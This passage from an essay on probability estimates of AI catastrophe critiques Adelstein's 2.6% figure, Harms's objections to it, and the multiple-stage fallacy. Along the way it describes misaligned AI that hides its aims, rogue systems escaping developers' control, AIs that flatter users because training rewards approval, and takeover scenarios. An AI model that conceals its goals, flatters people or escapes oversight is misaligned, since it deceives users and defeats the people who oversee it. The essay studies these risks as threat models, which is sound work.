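and the total rises from 2.6% to 6.7%. A small leak in the safe futures adds more risk than the whole five-stage chain produced, because there are so many safe futures for it to affect.

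Adelstein could answer that his definition of alignment already rules this out. He accepted a paraphrase in which the large majority of these AIs end up aligned "such that there's no existential threat from them". But "them" could mean the aligned majority or all of the systems, and the second reading helps him only if he was thinking of lone rogues when he chose 70%. Dung raised the same problem with stretching survival stories to fit worlds with many AIs.

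The list may also be missing ways to survive, such as Dung's world in which rival AIs keep one another in check. If this balance had a 20% chance of saving humanity after all five of Adelstein's stories had failed, the risk would drop from 2.6% to 2.1%. For an estimate this low, missing routes to catastrophe can matter far more than missing routes to survival.

Harms also counted misuse among the omitted routes, because a bioweapon kills people whether or not a human ordered the attack. That objection is about which event to estimate. Adelstein had explicitly excluded misuse and given it 8%, so adding the two estimates gives a total of about 10.6%.

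### What the stages have in common

Adelstein expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy and answered the charge in his review. He accepted that people make this error, but pointed out that they can also make the opposite error of forgetting to multiply at all. He said that he was "explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages", and that his case differed from Silver's forecast about Trump. He thought that a candidate who had passed the first three stages would very likely pass the rest, but that a world with misaligned AI and no warning shots was still far from certain to end in catastrophe.

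So Adelstein was using the right rule. Harms replied that intending to condition on the earlier failures isn't the same as doing it, and his best evidence was the list of reasons Adelstein gave for the second 70%. Those reasons included steering an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. Ordinary training consists largely of those two things, and by that stage it has already failed. Harms called this double counting. He made the same complaint about the last stage, where Adelstein thought an AI might need experiments that it couldn't run discreetly. An AI that has reached that stage hasn't been caught and stopped, so it may not have to be discreet.

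The stages also have an obvious common cause, the difficulty of alignment. If training tends to produce systems that only appear to share our goals, then both ordinary training and better methods are likely to fail, and a system that hides its aims is less likely to reveal them in a near miss. The numbers in the following illustration are invented, except for the averages, which match Adelstein's percentages.

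| | Ordinary training works | Better methods work | Near miss leads to shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy (75% likely) | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Alignment is hard (25% likely) | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 70% | 70% | 60% |

Within each row, the three outcomes are independent. The chance that all three fail is

0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.144

compared with 0.036 when we multiply the averages. Including the first and last stages brings the risk to 10.4%, four times Adelstein's figure. If the common cause affected only the two alignment stages, the risk would be 6.0%. With the 5% leak from lone rogues as well as the full common cause, it would be 13.9%.

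These higher totals apply only if Adelstein's percentages are averages over easy and hard worlds. If they already allow for the earlier failures, as he said they do, the 2.6% stands. The example can be used to check the second 70%. The hard world is 75% likely once ordinary training has failed, so better methods would have to work 63% of the time in that world, rather than the assumed 10%, to have a 70% chance overall. Someone who believes this can keep the second 70%, but someone who finds 63% absurd for a world where alignment is hard has probably not updated enough on the first failure.

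Dependence between the stages could also lower the risk. A visible failure of ordinary training might bring more money and talent into the search for better methods, and a badly misaligned AI might be easier to notice than a subtly misaligned one. Harms didn't work out how strongly the stages are linked, so he showed that 2.6% may be too low, but not by how much.

Harms also criticized Adelstein's reason for not moving closer to the higher estimates of people he respects. Adelstein wrote that if we take "the outside view on each step", many of the steps are considerably uncertain, so the total will still be low. An outside view judges a case by what usually happens in similar cases. Harms answered with a parody in which humanity has to survive each of the next hundred years of superintelligence, and 99% seems a reasonable outside view for a year like 2093 that nobody knows much about. Applying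 99% to every year gives a 63% chance that everyone dies. Adelstein's low risk and Harms's high one come from the same method of giving each step a cautious-sounding number without considering what the world would be like by then.

### Lower numbers for the same stages

The largest disagreement is over ordinary training. Adelstein's main example was RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Harms took him to mean RLHF alone, and thought there was less than a 70% chance that anyone would make meaningful use of it to build superintelligence. A commenter, 1a3orn, pointed out that Adelstein was using "RLHF" as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods in general. Harms confirmed this with Adelstein and added a correction. The objection to RLHF in particular therefore doesn't count against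 the 70%.

Harms also had broader reasons for doubt. He thinks today's models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do much harm when they go wrong. Training on human approval also rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. He wrote that an AI trained by slaveholders would have learned to argue for slavery. Adelstein had cited the "nice and friendly" behaviour of existing models as evidence, but he conceded to Harms in private that this was less niceness than a lack of agency, meaning that the models did little to pursue goals of their own. This weakens Adelstein's case, because the estimate is about systems that do pursue goals.

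They also disagreed about how far good behaviour will carry over to new situations. Natural selection gave people drives that led to children in the environment where they evolved, but people with those same drives now use condoms. Adelstein replied that AI developers, unlike evolution, can look ahead and deliberately train for unfamiliar situations. Harms agreed that this difference is important and offers some hope, but he doubted that developers will foresee enough. He gave the example of a digital copy of a person who edits their own mind until they only want to do accounting. Almost nothing in a model's training would prepare it to deal with such a being. Halving Adelstein's 70% chance that ordinary training works would raise the total to 5.6%.

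The dispute over better methods is about whether people can check alignment research done by AI. Adelstein thought they could, even if the AI doing it was misaligned. Harms compared the task to computer security, where reviewing 90% of a contractor's banking software doesn't make your money 90% safe. He also cited Yudkowsky's remark that people have argued for a decade over whether Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, is right about alignment. Both are humans whom Yudkowsky considers honest, and an AI might not be honest.

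Harms found Adelstein's 60% estimate for a shutdown "insanely overconfident." For a shutdown to happen, the AI has to be scary, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. Harms quoted Adelstein's own arithmetic to him, which showed that five steps at 80% each come to about one in three. Using one in three instead of 60% for a shutdown would make the total risk 4.4%.

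But this argument repeats the multiple-stage fallacy that its target was accused of committing. Five steps can have a joint probability of 60% if each is about 90% likely given the ones before. Governments that have already noticed a dangerous AI, joined forces and beaten it would surely be more willing to ban it than governments are today. The five steps are a useful reminder of what a shutdown involves, but listing them doesn't show that 60% is too high.

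Harms's prediction about how governments would behave is a better argument. He expects them to respond to an AI-made bioweapon by closing civilian projects and spending heavily on their own, in a race with other countries. Adelstein expected a reaction like the one against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but Harms noted that countries kept running and building reactors. When asked for the smallest incident that would be enough, Adelstein suggested the first murder by an AI, or an AI running a long-lasting criminal enterprise.

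In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Robins (2026) explained why his overall estimate had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, even though he had become more optimistic about this stage. After several incidents in 2026 in which developers lost control of AI systems, companies and officials showed new interest in changing how they develop AI. Robins became more hopeful because dangers now seemed more likely to emerge gradually, but he still gave only a 30% chance that developers would catch a rogue superintelligence in time to stop it. If we use his 30% in place of Adelstein's 60%, the total is 4.5%.

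### Both sides in the same form

Harms proposed replacing the five stages with two: we might not build superintelligence, perhaps because of a warning shot, and if we do build it, things might be fine. Survival is still an OR and catastrophe is still an AND, so he and Adelstein were never using different logical forms. With the shutdown moved into the first stage, Adelstein's numbers become a 14.9% chance that humanity never builds superintelligence or stops in time, and a 97% chance that things are fine otherwise:

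0.851 × 0.030 = 0.026

Merging or moving stages, as Harms requests, therefore doesn't change the total unless seeing the 97% leads Adelstein to revise it. Adding the omitted routes, correcting the double counting, or assigning lower probabilities to alignment would change the total in either layout.

The first stage also has little to do with the book's title, which is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban, and Harms complained that Adelstein was treating the possibility of a ban as a reason to doubt them. Leaving out the 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence raises Adelstein's estimate of the risk only to 2.9%.

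Harms considers anyone who puts that conditional risk below 5% either overconfident or uninformed. Adelstein's estimate is close to this threshold and would reach it if he lowered the chance he gives better alignment methods from 70% to 48%. Reaching a 90% risk once someone has built superintelligence would take much larger changes. He would have to lower the chances of the four remaining survival stories from 70%, 70%, 60% and 20% to about 3% each. The invented common cause and omitted route together raised his total only to 13.9%, so most of the gap between his estimate and the book's must come from different beliefs about alignment and about people's ability to stop a dangerous AI.

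Adelstein defended the estimate on 10 February 2026 in a podcast debate with Liron Shapira, Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026). Shapira, who puts the risk at 50%, raised the multiple-stage fallacy again. His other main argument, about alignment, was that he expects developers to build "goal engines", powerful systems that work out how to achieve any goal, and to wrap them in friendly personalities. If someone steals or copies the engine without its wrapper, the friendliness of today's models offers little protection. This is a reason to doubt the 70% for ordinary training, and it would apply equally to a two-stage estimate. Neither changed the other's mind, though they agreed that a global pause in AI development might become necessary.
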